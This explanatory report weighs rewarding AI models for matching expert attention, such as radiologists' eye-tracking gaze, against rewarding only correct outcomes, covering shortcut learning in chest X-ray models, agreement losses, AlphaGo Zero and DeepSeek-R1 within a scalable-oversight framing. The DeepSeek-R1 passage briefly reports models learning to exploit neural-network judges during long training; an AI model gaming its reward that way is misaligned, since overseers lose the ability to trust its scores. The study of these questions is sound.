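# Should AI Oversight Reward Models for Attending Where Human Experts Attend?

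## How a model is trained to look where experts look

An eye tracker is a camera that follows a person's pupils to work out where on a screen they are looking. Researchers in medical AI use eye trackers to record the path of radiologists' eyes over X-rays, and use the recordings to train models that read the same kind of image. They hope that a model that bases its answers on the parts of the image a specialist inspects will make fewer mistakes, or at least mistakes that a specialist can spot. The same idea applies to text outside medicine. For example, a person can underline the words in a film review that show the writer hated the film, and a text classifier can learn to rely on those words.

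Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, describe one such model, GazeX, which writes a report from a chest X-ray. They compared it with radiologists who had read the same films. On one film, only one radiologist, called C in the paper, reported an opacity behind the heart, a pale area where the lung ought to look dark. GazeX reported it too, and picked out the same region. Lee and colleagues present this as a strength of the model. But when they count errors elsewhere in the paper, they treat the majority of the radiologists as correct, and by that standard both C and GazeX would have raised a false alarm.

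Training could reward such a model for attending where radiologists attend, or only for reaching the right diagnosis. The second option requires someone who knows the right diagnosis, and here the specialists disagreed. To reward attention, developers have to choose which experts' gaze to use, and they need some reason to think that the area an expert looked at is what determined the expert's judgement.

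### What the expert supplies and what the model supplies

"Where the expert attended" can mean at least three things, and GazeX learned from a dataset that records them separately. Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built the dataset with five chest radiologists and described it in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*. While a radiologist looked at a film and dictated a report, a tracker sampled the position of one eye a thousand times a second. Software then sorted the samples into fixations (short pauses on one spot) and saccades (the fast jumps between them). After dictating, the radiologist picked the abnormalities from a list, drew an ellipse around each one and gave it a degree of certainty. The dataset holds 3,032 recordings for 2,616 films.

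One session therefore records where the expert's eyes rested, what the expert marked as evidence, and what the expert said. The ellipses and the words are both rationales, meaning words, regions or reasons that a person gives as grounds for a judgement. Fixations are not rationales, because people don't offer them as grounds for a judgement. A radiologist may look at a rib to rule out a fracture, at a corner of the lung out of routine, or at the on-screen button that ends the dictation. A cue can also sway the judgement without appearing in the report or the ellipses, and is then called a tacit cue.

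These records agree only in part. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.380 between a heat map of each reader's fixations and the ellipses that the same reader drew. A pooled map of where radiologists look on any chest film, fitted to the chest in question, correlated with the ellipses at 0.326. So the fixations carry information about the particular film, but most of the match arises because radiologists look at lungs and hearts, and abnormalities occur there. Readers also disagree about where to draw the ellipses. When two readers marked the same kind of finding, the overlap of their ellipses (the shared area divided by the whole area covered) averaged 0.75 for an enlarged heart but only 0.27 for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

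The phrase "where the model looks" is just as ambiguous. Most current vision-language models, which take in images and text together, cut the image into a grid of patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. To produce the next word of an answer, the model computes an attention weight for every earlier token and mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions. These weights are easy to read off, and *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) notes that researchers often use them as a stand-in for what the model is focusing on. But each set of weights belongs to only one of the network's many layers, and the content of a patch can reach the answer by other routes.

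An attribution map estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Papers on images usually call it a saliency map. One of the many methods for computing it multiplies each input value by the rate at which the output would change if that value changed slightly; another combines the attention weights of all the layers. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, call a technique local if it uses a single layer and global if it follows information through the whole network. Attribution maps can resemble human gaze even when the model wasn't trained to match it. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, found that on one measure, maps from a common technique matched a radiologist's gaze about as closely as another radiologist's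 gaze did.

Attention weights and attribution maps don't establish which cues change a model's output. Finding that out requires changing the input. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided chest X-rays into 256 squares, blanked out one square at a time, ran the model on each altered image, and recorded how far its margin in favour of its original answer moved. If removing a square moves the margin, the model was using that square. In the vision-language models they tested, attention maps did not track this causal use. The method has limits. Its results may depend on the colour chosen for the blank, and it can miss a lesion smaller than a square. A diffuse cue, which is a real signal spread over the whole input, may well survive the removal of any one square, so that every square appears unimportant.

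Causal use matters because a model can get the right answer through a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose one hospital prints a marker on the films of its sickest patients. A model could score well there by relying on the marker, even if its attention map highlighted the lungs.

### From fixations to a target

A model cannot learn to match a list of fixations as it stands. Suppose a reading contains N fixations, the i-th at position (xᵢ, yᵢ) and lasting dᵢ seconds. The usual recipe places a small Gaussian hill on each fixation, with a height proportional to its duration, and adds the hills together:

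H(x, y) = Σᵢ dᵢ · exp( −[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)²] / 2σ² )

H is the gaze map. The width σ is commonly one degree of visual angle, or a little over a centimetre on the screen the REFLACX radiologists used. The blur represents measurement error, since the tracker was off by 0.44 degrees on average in the main phase of the study, even after careful calibration.

Next comes the patch grid. For each patch j, add up the gaze map inside the patch and divide by the total over the image:

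gⱼ = (sum of H over patch j) / (sum of H over all patches)

The numbers gⱼ are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Roughly, gⱼ is the share of looking time that fell on patch j, after smoothing. Attention weights over the same patches, once scaled to add up to 1, form a distribution of the same length. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a divergence between the two therefore directly measures how closely they match.

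Researchers have to decide which gaze data to use. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the strongest part of each gaze map and discards the rest as noise. GazeX uses only the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist names a finding, because radiologists in the REFLACX recordings were most often looking at an abnormality about that long before they named it in their dictation.

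The timing of gaze matters because a radiologist looks for several findings in one reading. In *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) counted a median of 114 fixations per reading and tested how well the resulting gaze map locates any one finding. In 987 test cases, the peak of the raw map fell inside the region the radiologist had marked 40.6% of the time. A map without gaze data, showing only where findings of that type usually occur, reached 50.4%. Restricting the gaze to a time window around the sentence that mentions the finding raised the figure to 62.1%. Adding the finding's usual location and words such as "left" or "upper" from the report raised it to 79.2%, and a small trained network reached 82.5%.

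Yet in 99.5% of the cases, at least one fixation landed inside the marked region. The experts also looked at many other places, and the raw map does not distinguish these from the relevant one. A good "expert gaze" training target is therefore built from the dictation and a set of hand-drawn ellipses as well as the eye-tracking data.

### The joint loss

Supervised training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's response is from the desired one. To make a model match an expert's attention as well as the expert's answer, researchers add a second loss to the first:

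L = L_task + λ · L_agreement

L_task measures error on the task, such as how little probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. L_agreement measures the mismatch between the expert's gaze or rationale and a map taken from the model. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets how much the mismatch counts, and at λ = 0 the expert's attention has no effect on training.

A common choice for L_agreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for expert gaze g and model attention s is

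KL(g‖s) = Σⱼ gⱼ · ln(gⱼ / sⱼ)

It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less weight to patches on which the expert spent time. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take an image with only four patches, where the radiologist spent most of the time on patch 1 and the model puts most of its attention on patch 2:

| Patch | Expert gaze g | Model attention s | g · ln(g/s) |
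|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.17 |

The divergence is about 1.17 nats. Suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.8. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L_task is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At λ = 0.001, the mismatch with the radiologist adds 0.00117, roughly half a percent of the total loss. At λ = 10, it adds 11.7, about 98% of the total of 11.9.

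λ sets how much weight training gives to looking in the right place relative to getting the diagnosis right. Suppose a change to the model would make its attention match the gaze exactly but cut the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.8 to 0.5, a coin toss. L_task would rise by 0.47. At λ = 10, the weighted gaze term would fall by 11.7, so training would favour the change. At λ = 0.001, that term would fall by only about 0.001, so training would not favour it. The break-even point is near λ = 0.4.

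The model can also easily lower the penalty without learning where the opacity is. If it spreads its attention evenly over the four patches, the divergence drops from 1.17 to about 0.45.

The two values of λ come from an experiment with robots. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they steered robot arms through a camera feed, and trained the robot's control model with a KL term of this kind. Averaged over six tasks, the robot succeeded in 59.5% of trials without the gaze term, 73.5% with λ = 0.001, and 38.0% with λ = 10. The benefit had already disappeared at λ = 0.01, where the robot succeeded in 58.0% of trials.

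A small λ can have a large effect because its influence depends on the size of the task loss. A robot's loss on its movements is not on the same scale as the cross-entropy of a diagnosis. Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes on the Image*, use a gaze weight of 0.3 for chest X-rays and describe it as 30% of the training signal, but that would be true only if the losses happened to have the right relative sizes.

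The formula doesn't specify which part of the model the expert's map constrains. Pani and colleagues apply the formula to attention weights in one late layer. Ferreira and colleagues apply it to an attribution map over text, with the words a person highlighted as the target. *Shedding light on ai in radiology* (Neves, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024), a review of 60 studies, describes models with an extra branch that predicts the radiologist's gaze map while the main branch makes the diagnosis. GazeX is roughly this kind of model, since it learns to predict where radiologists looked and in what order.

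Each of these designs uses the expert's attention to constrain a map or an additional output, and the designers expect the cues behind the model's decision to change accordingly. Neves and colleagues also describe a blunter method, which removes from the input the patches that did not matter to the radiologist. This would prevent the model from using those patches, but these systems still pass the full image to the last layer by a separate route to preserve the relations between patches.

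### Rewards and tests

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces whole answers of its own, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right. In *Vision-G1* (2025), a vision-language model trained to reason about images, a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. The algorithm draws several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four are right, each right answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1. A right answer gets the same score whether it is based on the opacity or on a printed marker.

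A process reward, by contrast, depends on how the model reached its result. In this report, *agreement reward* means any training signal, whether a reward or a loss term, that favours a match with expert gaze or rationales. Most published experiments with agreement rewards add a loss term during supervised training and do not use a reinforcement-learning reward.

A loss term has a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each patch's score. With standard (softmax) attention, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the raw score of patch j is sⱼ − gⱼ. In the four-patch example, training raises the score of patch 1 and lowers the score of patch 2, each with a gradient of size 0.6λ, and the gradient for the other two patches is zero. A reward is a single number for a complete answer, so the model has to find better behaviour by trial and error. But the scoring rule doesn't need a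 gradient, so it can also judge things the model writes out, such as the coordinates of the spot it is describing. *GazeVLM* (2026) uses a reward to train where a model looks, penalising redundant looks and crediting geometrically valid ones, but neither criterion compares the model's looks with a human's gaze.

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) used human gaze in imitation training but not in the reward for reinforcement learning. They gave a large model recorded fixations to guide it in writing worked solutions, then trained a smaller model to imitate those solutions. In the reinforcement learning that followed, 95% of the reward was for a correct answer and 5% was for correct format.

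An outcome reward requires a person or program that can tell whether an answer is right. Scalable oversight means supervising models on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. A technique from radiology is interesting for AI safety because people may be able to check the grounds for a model's answer even when nobody can check the answer itself. It is a separate question whether an expert's grounds remain a good standard for a model that sees more than the expert does.

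Researchers often check whether this training helps through out-of-domain testing, in which the test data come from a different source than the training data. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers on sentences from one collection of film reviews and tested them on reviews from Yelp, Amazon and IMDB. A shortcut that improves accuracy on the training source is likely to reduce it on the others.

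Researchers usually measure diagnostic performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen film with the disease than to a randomly chosen film without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Riju and colleagues report a 4.4% rise in AUC from adding fixations. AUC does not measure which cue produced the ranking, so a shortcut that happens to hold in the test data will raise it just as a real sign of disease would.

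Some researchers, including the GazeX team, favour training models to look where experts look. They think the way experts look reflects knowledge that diagnostic labels leave out, and that a model that looks the same way will be more accurate and easier for a clinician to check. Others would reward only results, because they think the right answer is what matters and that human attention, with its detours and omissions, may steer a model away from better cues. A third view, illustrated by the work of Sarch and colleagues, is that expert attention should guide where a model looks at first, and results should guide it after that.

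## The case for rewarding agreement with experts

People who favour rewarding models for agreeing with experts start from the problem of shortcuts. Their best evidence comes from chest X-ray models that learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

### Models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to labels taken from the text of radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two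 sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

The network could earn much of the higher score without detecting pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia films in the combined set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the films without pneumonia came from the NIH. Given one film with pneumonia and one without, a rule that simply ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film would order them correctly about 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both films come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test films. The network was not given the hospital, but the films contain enough information to identify it. A second network, trained only to identify the source, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films.

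The Indiana films might have been harder to read, so Zech and colleagues also built artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and the cohorts differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on films from Indiana as on new films from the two training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on new films from the training hospitals but did not improve on those from Indiana. The disease looked the same in every cohort, and only how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis had changed.

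A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups built detectors with films of infected patients from one collection and films of everyone else from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this design with 408 positive films, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections then predicts the label perfectly. Their networks scored highly on held-out films from the same collections but lost half of that performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain.

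To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the films. Radiographers place a small letter on each film to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the letter differed between the collections. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative film cut the network's odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the positive film and raised them about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much, and only four raised the negative film's score as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film also raised the odds, about 700-fold. The networks did respond to cloudiness in the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to real signs.

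Better data helps, though not reliably. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on positive and negative films from a single Spanish region, and these too did much worse on outside films. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. Sharpness and contrast alone helped to separate positive from negative films in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for this and adds that more data does not necessarily cure it.

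### What the labels leave open

A small example shows why more labels of the same kind may not help. Suppose that every COVID-19 film in the training data has a cloudy patch in the lungs (s = 1) and a letter in a certain style (m = 1), and that every other film has neither. A simple model gives each film the score

a·s + b·m

On the training films s and m are always equal, so the score depends only on the sum a + b. A model that uses only the lungs (a = 4, b = 0) gives every training film the same score as a model that uses only the letter (a = 0, b = 4). The two models have the same loss, and another million films from the same sources would not separate them. Many training methods mildly favor small weights, which would lead to a = b = 2, a model that relies on the letter for half of its score. Training therefore needs some information besides the labels to choose between these models.

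Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, broke it with an expert's annotations. The expert marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. In simplified form the loss is

L = L_task + λ · Σ_d A_d · (∂f/∂x_d)²

Here f is the model's output and x_d is one input value, such as the brightness of one pixel. A_d is 1 if the expert marked that value as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative is how fast the output changes as that value changes. In the example, the derivative with respect to the letter is b, so the penalty is λb². Any λ above zero leads to b = 0 and a = 4, without reducing accuracy on the training films. On several datasets, Ross and colleagues found that models trained with such penalties generalised much better when conditions changed between training and test.

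On real films, a cloudy patch is often fainter than a printed letter, so a model that stops using the letter loses some accuracy on the training data. λ has to be large enough to offset that loss.

Developers could instead look for shortcuts by testing at other hospitals, which requires no expert attention. DeGrave and colleagues warn that this can fail because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Their networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both new and old hospitals. If infection rates differ between men and women in both places, a network that has only learned to recognise sex will score better on the outside test than it should.

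Another remedy is adversarial training. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier so that its results would not depend on the direction of the beam. In this method, a second network is trained to recover the unwanted information from the classifier, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. The classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard one, without any gaze data, so expert attention is not the only defence against shortcuts. But the method requires developers to know what the confounder is and to have a record of it for each film. It also fails on data like the COVID-19 collections, where all the positive films come from one source and all the negative films from another, because a network that cannot distinguish the sources also cannot distinguish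 the diagnoses.

An expert's gaze map marks where the evidence is, so a penalty for looking elsewhere covers the letter, the shoulders and any other confounders there that nobody thought to list. This seems to be the best argument for agreement rewards over the alternatives, but it only applies to shortcuts that have a location. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole film, so a network could match a radiologist's gaze exactly and still recognise the source of a COVIDx film from how sharp the lungs look.

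### Cheap to record and easier to check

Marking irrelevant pixels or drawing outlines takes up a specialist's time, whereas radiologists look at films anyway. In *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues describe gaze as "passively and cheaply collected". They computed four numbers for each reading: the longest time spent on any one patch, the longest time on any small neighbourhood of patches, the number of different patches visited, and the total time. They used these to guess whether each image was abnormal, with true labels only for a small validation set, and trained a network on the guesses. For collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the network came within 0.05 AUC of one trained on true labels, but it needed about twice as many films to reach the same performance.

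Gaze data is less useful per film than hand-drawn ellipses. In *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* (2023), a team at the University of Utah used the REFLACX recordings to train a network to mark abnormalities. Gaze for the full set of films was about as useful as ellipses for 15% of them, so one film with ellipses was as useful as about seven with gaze. Gaze is therefore cheaper only if recording it for about seven films costs less than drawing ellipses on one. That might well be the case if hospitals fitted eye trackers to their reading stations, but the REFLACX radiologists read their films in a dedicated study.

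Agreement with experts can also make a model's answers easier to check, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. A supervisor who receives only the answer "collapsed lung" has to read the film again to check it. Lee and colleagues designed GazeX to supply, with each finding, the region it refers to and the order in which the model inspected the film. They call these "verifiable evidence artifacts". Many radiologists follow the ABCDEF routine: airways, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, external structures and foreign material. If the model follows a similar order, a radiologist can see any step it skipped and check each finding by looking at one region.

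A radiologist can check the model's reasons quickly because they are the kind radiologists already use. If one of the COVID-19 networks had presented the printed letter as its evidence, a radiologist could have rejected that evidence without knowing whether the patient was infected. DeGrave and colleagues first suspected the shortcuts in much this way, when their saliency maps highlighted letters, image edges and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. They then tested some of these suspicions with the editing experiments. This kind of check could serve scalable oversight.

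According to Welsh Country's *Researchers Create AI to Examine Medical Images*, a team in Cardiff recorded over 100,000 eye movements from 13 radiologists and trained a model, CXRSalNet, to predict which parts of a chest X-ray matter for diagnosis. Combining it with other AI systems improved diagnostic performance by up to 1.5%. Richard White, the radiologist who led the clinical side, said earlier radiology AI had lacked knowledge of the "specific review areas that should always be evaluated."

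Nobody has yet shown that such evidence helps radiologists catch more errors. Lee and colleagues write that they have not yet measured how GazeX affects reporting speed, missed findings and false alarms. Checking a highlighted region is also useful only if that region led the model to its finding.

### How large the gains are

Recent radiology papers report that gaze data also improves accuracy. The first version of *Eyes on the Image*, by Riju and colleagues, reports that AUC rose from 0.821 to 0.849 and F1 from 0.597 to 0.631. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are real with the share of real findings that the model reports. The study used 2,877 chest X-rays with eye-tracking recordings, including 1,984 for training and 400 for the final test.

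The gaze penalty accounts for almost none of this. The model with the best figures had also trained on the 493 films of the validation set, which gave it a quarter more data than the others. Before that extra training, the model with the gaze penalty had an AUC of 0.823 and an F1 of 0.597. The same design without gaze, trained on images, labels, anatomical boxes and transcripts, had 0.822 and 0.597. The fixations helped more in a third variant, which used them as extra information during training but wasn't penalized when its map differed from them. It had 0.834 and 0.622.

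*Seeing Like Radiologists*, by Liu and colleagues, provides better evidence for an agreement loss. It describes CoGaze, a model pre-trained on 240,422 images, of which 1,711 (about 0.7%) came with gaze data. For those images, training matched each sentence of the radiologist's dictation to the image patches the radiologist was looking at while saying it. Liu and colleagues then used the model to write reports and scored them with CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 standard observations from a report. Adding the gaze loss to a basic version of the model raised F1 from 0.507 to 0.522.

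That is a modest gain from very little gaze data. Information about the patient's history and the reason for the scan mattered more. Without it, the full model's F1 fell from 0.525 to 0.499. F1 also rose with the amount of gaze data, from 0.489 with 18 samples to 0.507 with 182, 0.517 with 856 and 0.525 with all 1,711. Liu and colleagues take this rise as evidence that even a small amount of gaze data helps. But the version with 18 samples did worse than the basic version with no gaze loss, so a very small sample may do harm. The largest gain they advertise, 23 points of AUC in detecting tuberculosis without task-specific training, is over other groups' models, not over CoGaze without its gaze data.

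GazeX learned from more than 30,000 key frames of eye-tracking data from five radiologists. Lee and colleagues compared it with Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model they had fine-tuned on boxes drawn around the same radiologists' gaze. GazeX's predictions of where a radiologist would look correlated with the actual positions at 0.63 both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for Qwen2-VL. GazeX also missed fewer findings and had higher precision, judged against the majority opinion of the radiologists. Its diagnostic scores fell when Lee and colleagues removed any one of the three training components that taught it to inspect a film like a radiologist.

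A sceptic can reply that gaze teaches a model to point at abnormalities without making it any better at detecting them. The Utah study supports this. The team trained one network on 187,519 films with diagnostic labels only, and others on the same films plus 1,724 with either gaze data or ellipses drawn by radiologists. Training on gaze raised the overlap between the regions the network marked and the radiologists' ellipses from 0.201 to 0.256, and training on ellipses raised it to 0.335. AUC barely changed, from 0.767 with labels only to 0.765 with either kind of annotation. Noise in the gaze data can't fully explain this, because the ellipses did not improve detection either. The Utah team suspects that the annotations had little to add because there were already so many labelled films.

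Defenders can fairly answer that the AUC stayed flat because the test films came from the same hospital as the training films, where giving up a shortcut brings no advantage. But this answer also weakens the positive results. Riju and colleagues tested only on films from the same source as their training data. Liu and colleagues used films from other hospitals, but they measured what the gaze loss adds to the basic model only on films from the original source. Lee and colleagues ran GazeX on films from Indiana and compared it there with other groups' systems. The natural test would train models with and without gaze on cohorts like those of Zech and colleagues, in which the hospital predicts the diagnosis, and compare them at a third hospital. None of these papers reports such a test.

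Saab and colleagues' results are harder to answer. On their test for collapsed lungs, a network trained on images and labels alone had an AUC of 0.815. Two methods that push a network towards matching the gaze heat map lowered it to 0.789 and 0.783. On brain scans, one of these methods lowered AUC from 0.784 to 0.653. Saab and colleagues raised AUC to 0.830 for collapsed lungs and 0.808 for brain scans by having the network predict summary numbers, such as how long the radiologist looked at one area. As in *Eyes on the Image*, the gaze data held useful information, but matching the heat map was a poor way to extract it.

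Most of these scores are also limited because radiologists supply the standard of correctness. CheXbert checks whether a model mentions what the radiologist's report mentions, the labels in the Utah study come from reports, and Lee and colleagues count errors against a majority vote. If a model trained only on results learned to spot faint tumours that radiologists overlook, these tests would count each one it reported as a false alarm. If gaze training then taught it to ignore those tumours, its score would rise. Detecting such a loss requires labels that do not depend on anyone reading the film, such as those from a biopsy, the patient's later history, or the laboratory virus tests that supplied many of the labels in the Spanish COVID-19 data.

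## The case for rewarding only results

A reward that depends on radiologists' opinions teaches a model to stop reporting the tumours they overlook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue for rewards that avoid this dependence. They call the usual practice "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates what a model proposes before anyone has seen how it turns out.

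If an expert's rating is the reward, a proposal the expert underrates gets a low reward even if it would have worked well, and training makes the model less likely to propose it again. Silver and Sutton say that rewarding models this way usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on their performance. They would instead use grounded rewards, which come from the world after the model has acted. A model that designs materials would be rewarded for the measured strength of the material, and a tutoring model for the pupil's exam results.

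People can also supply grounded rewards, by reporting consequences instead of prejudging them. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good is doing this, unlike an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that it will be good.

Rewarding a model for matching an expert's gaze counts as prejudgement by Silver and Sutton's definition, though they do not discuss gaze. It is narrower than having an expert rate answers, because a rater can recognise an answer better than their own, while a gaze map records only where the expert looked. A model trained to match that map may still draw better conclusions than the expert from the same part of the film, but it loses reward for using evidence anywhere else.

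They also argue that a model trained on human reasoning and expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People got past each view by testing it against the world. This history is a good reason not to treat expert reasoning as final, but a weaker reason to ignore it, since the people who overturned each view had usually learned it first.

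### What happened in Go

The best evidence for the argument comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, then described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only by playing against itself.

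Its neural network takes in the board and gives a probability pₐ for each move a, along with an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by these outputs. This search yields a better set of move probabilities, πₐ. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training then reduces

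(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ · ln pₐ

The first term in AlphaGo Zero's loss trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to match the search's distribution over moves. The second term works like the KL loss for gaze, which also pulls the network's distribution towards a target. The gaze target comes from a radiologist, whereas AlphaGo Zero's comes from its own search, which improves as the network gets better at predicting the winner.

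For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. They kept the same loss but set πₐ to 1 for the move the human had played, which turned the second term into an agreement loss. They then tested how well each network predicted the moves and the winners in games between professionals:

| Network | Moves predicted correctly | Error in predicting the winner |
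|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

(A block is a group of layers, and the error is a mean squared error, so lower is better.) The self-taught networks were worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting which professional would win. The smaller one also became a much stronger player than the human-trained one, which it beat within its first 24 hours of training. If DeepMind had picked the network that agreed more with professionals, it would have picked the weaker player.

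The comparison is imperfect. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, so some of its weakness may come from the quality of that play. Its training also gave the winner term a hundredth of the usual weight to avoid overfitting, which may explain part of its larger error in predicting winners.

The more famous results are harder to interpret because the network design also changed. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 29 million games against itself, reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The Lee Sedol version was rated 3,739. But in separate tests, the newer network design alone was worth roughly 1,200 points.

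AlphaGo Master was a closer rival. It used the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used some hand-designed features. It was rated 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, but it had beaten top professionals 60–0. Learning from human games first did not stop it from surpassing humans once training rewarded it for winning. How strong a model can become therefore seems to depend much more on what the reward measures throughout training than on where the model starts.

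### The moves where the program and the professionals differed

Suppose someone had added an agreement term to AlphaGo Zero's loss: −λ · ln p_h, where h is the move a professional chose. In any one position, the two move terms together are smallest when

p_h = (π_h + λ) / (1 + λ), and pₐ = πₐ / (1 + λ) for every other move

Suppose the search gives 0.9 to a new move and 0.05 to the professional's move. At λ = 0.1, the network would learn to give them about 0.82 and 0.14. At λ = 1, it would give them 0.45 and 0.525. The professional's move would become the network's first choice once λ rose above 0.85.

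The term pushes the network towards the professional's move, whether or not that move is better than the one the search prefers. When the two moves are the same, the term only makes the network more confident. It could also make the next search worse, because the network's probabilities guide that search. A new move found by the search would have a lower probability and so get fewer of the early simulations, although a long enough search could still show that it wins more often.

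After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common in professional games. It later came to prefer a variation that professionals had not known. A reward for agreeing with human experts would have favoured staying with the familiar sequence. Humans can learn from such discoveries, and researchers have since taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from a related program.

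In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Leech argues that the best human Go players must play suboptimal moves at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero matched professionals on only about half of moves. Leech expects experts in more complex fields to do no better, since Go has simple rules and quick feedback. But AlphaGo Zero's moves were not necessarily better wherever they differed from the professionals' moves.

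That inference is too strong. Leech concedes that it treats a game as a set of independent moves, and two different moves can be equally good. Even the network trained only on human games failed to predict 45.7% of the professionals' moves, so frequent mismatches do not require superhuman play. The prediction rates also describe the program's network without its search. On its own, that network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. The figures do not establish how often the full program would have chosen a different move from a professional, or how often it would have been right to do so.

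### Reasoning without worked examples

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar experiment with language models. Developers had usually trained models on worked solutions before using reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step for a model called R1-Zero. They suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried, and they thought written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts a learner needs.

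The reward had two equally weighted parts. The first was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running the model's code on test cases. The second was for format, which required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues also chose not to use a neural network to judge the answers or the steps, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

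On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Both final scores are well above the average human contestant's. The model also came to write longer solutions, go back over its steps and try alternatives, although the reward was not based on any of this.

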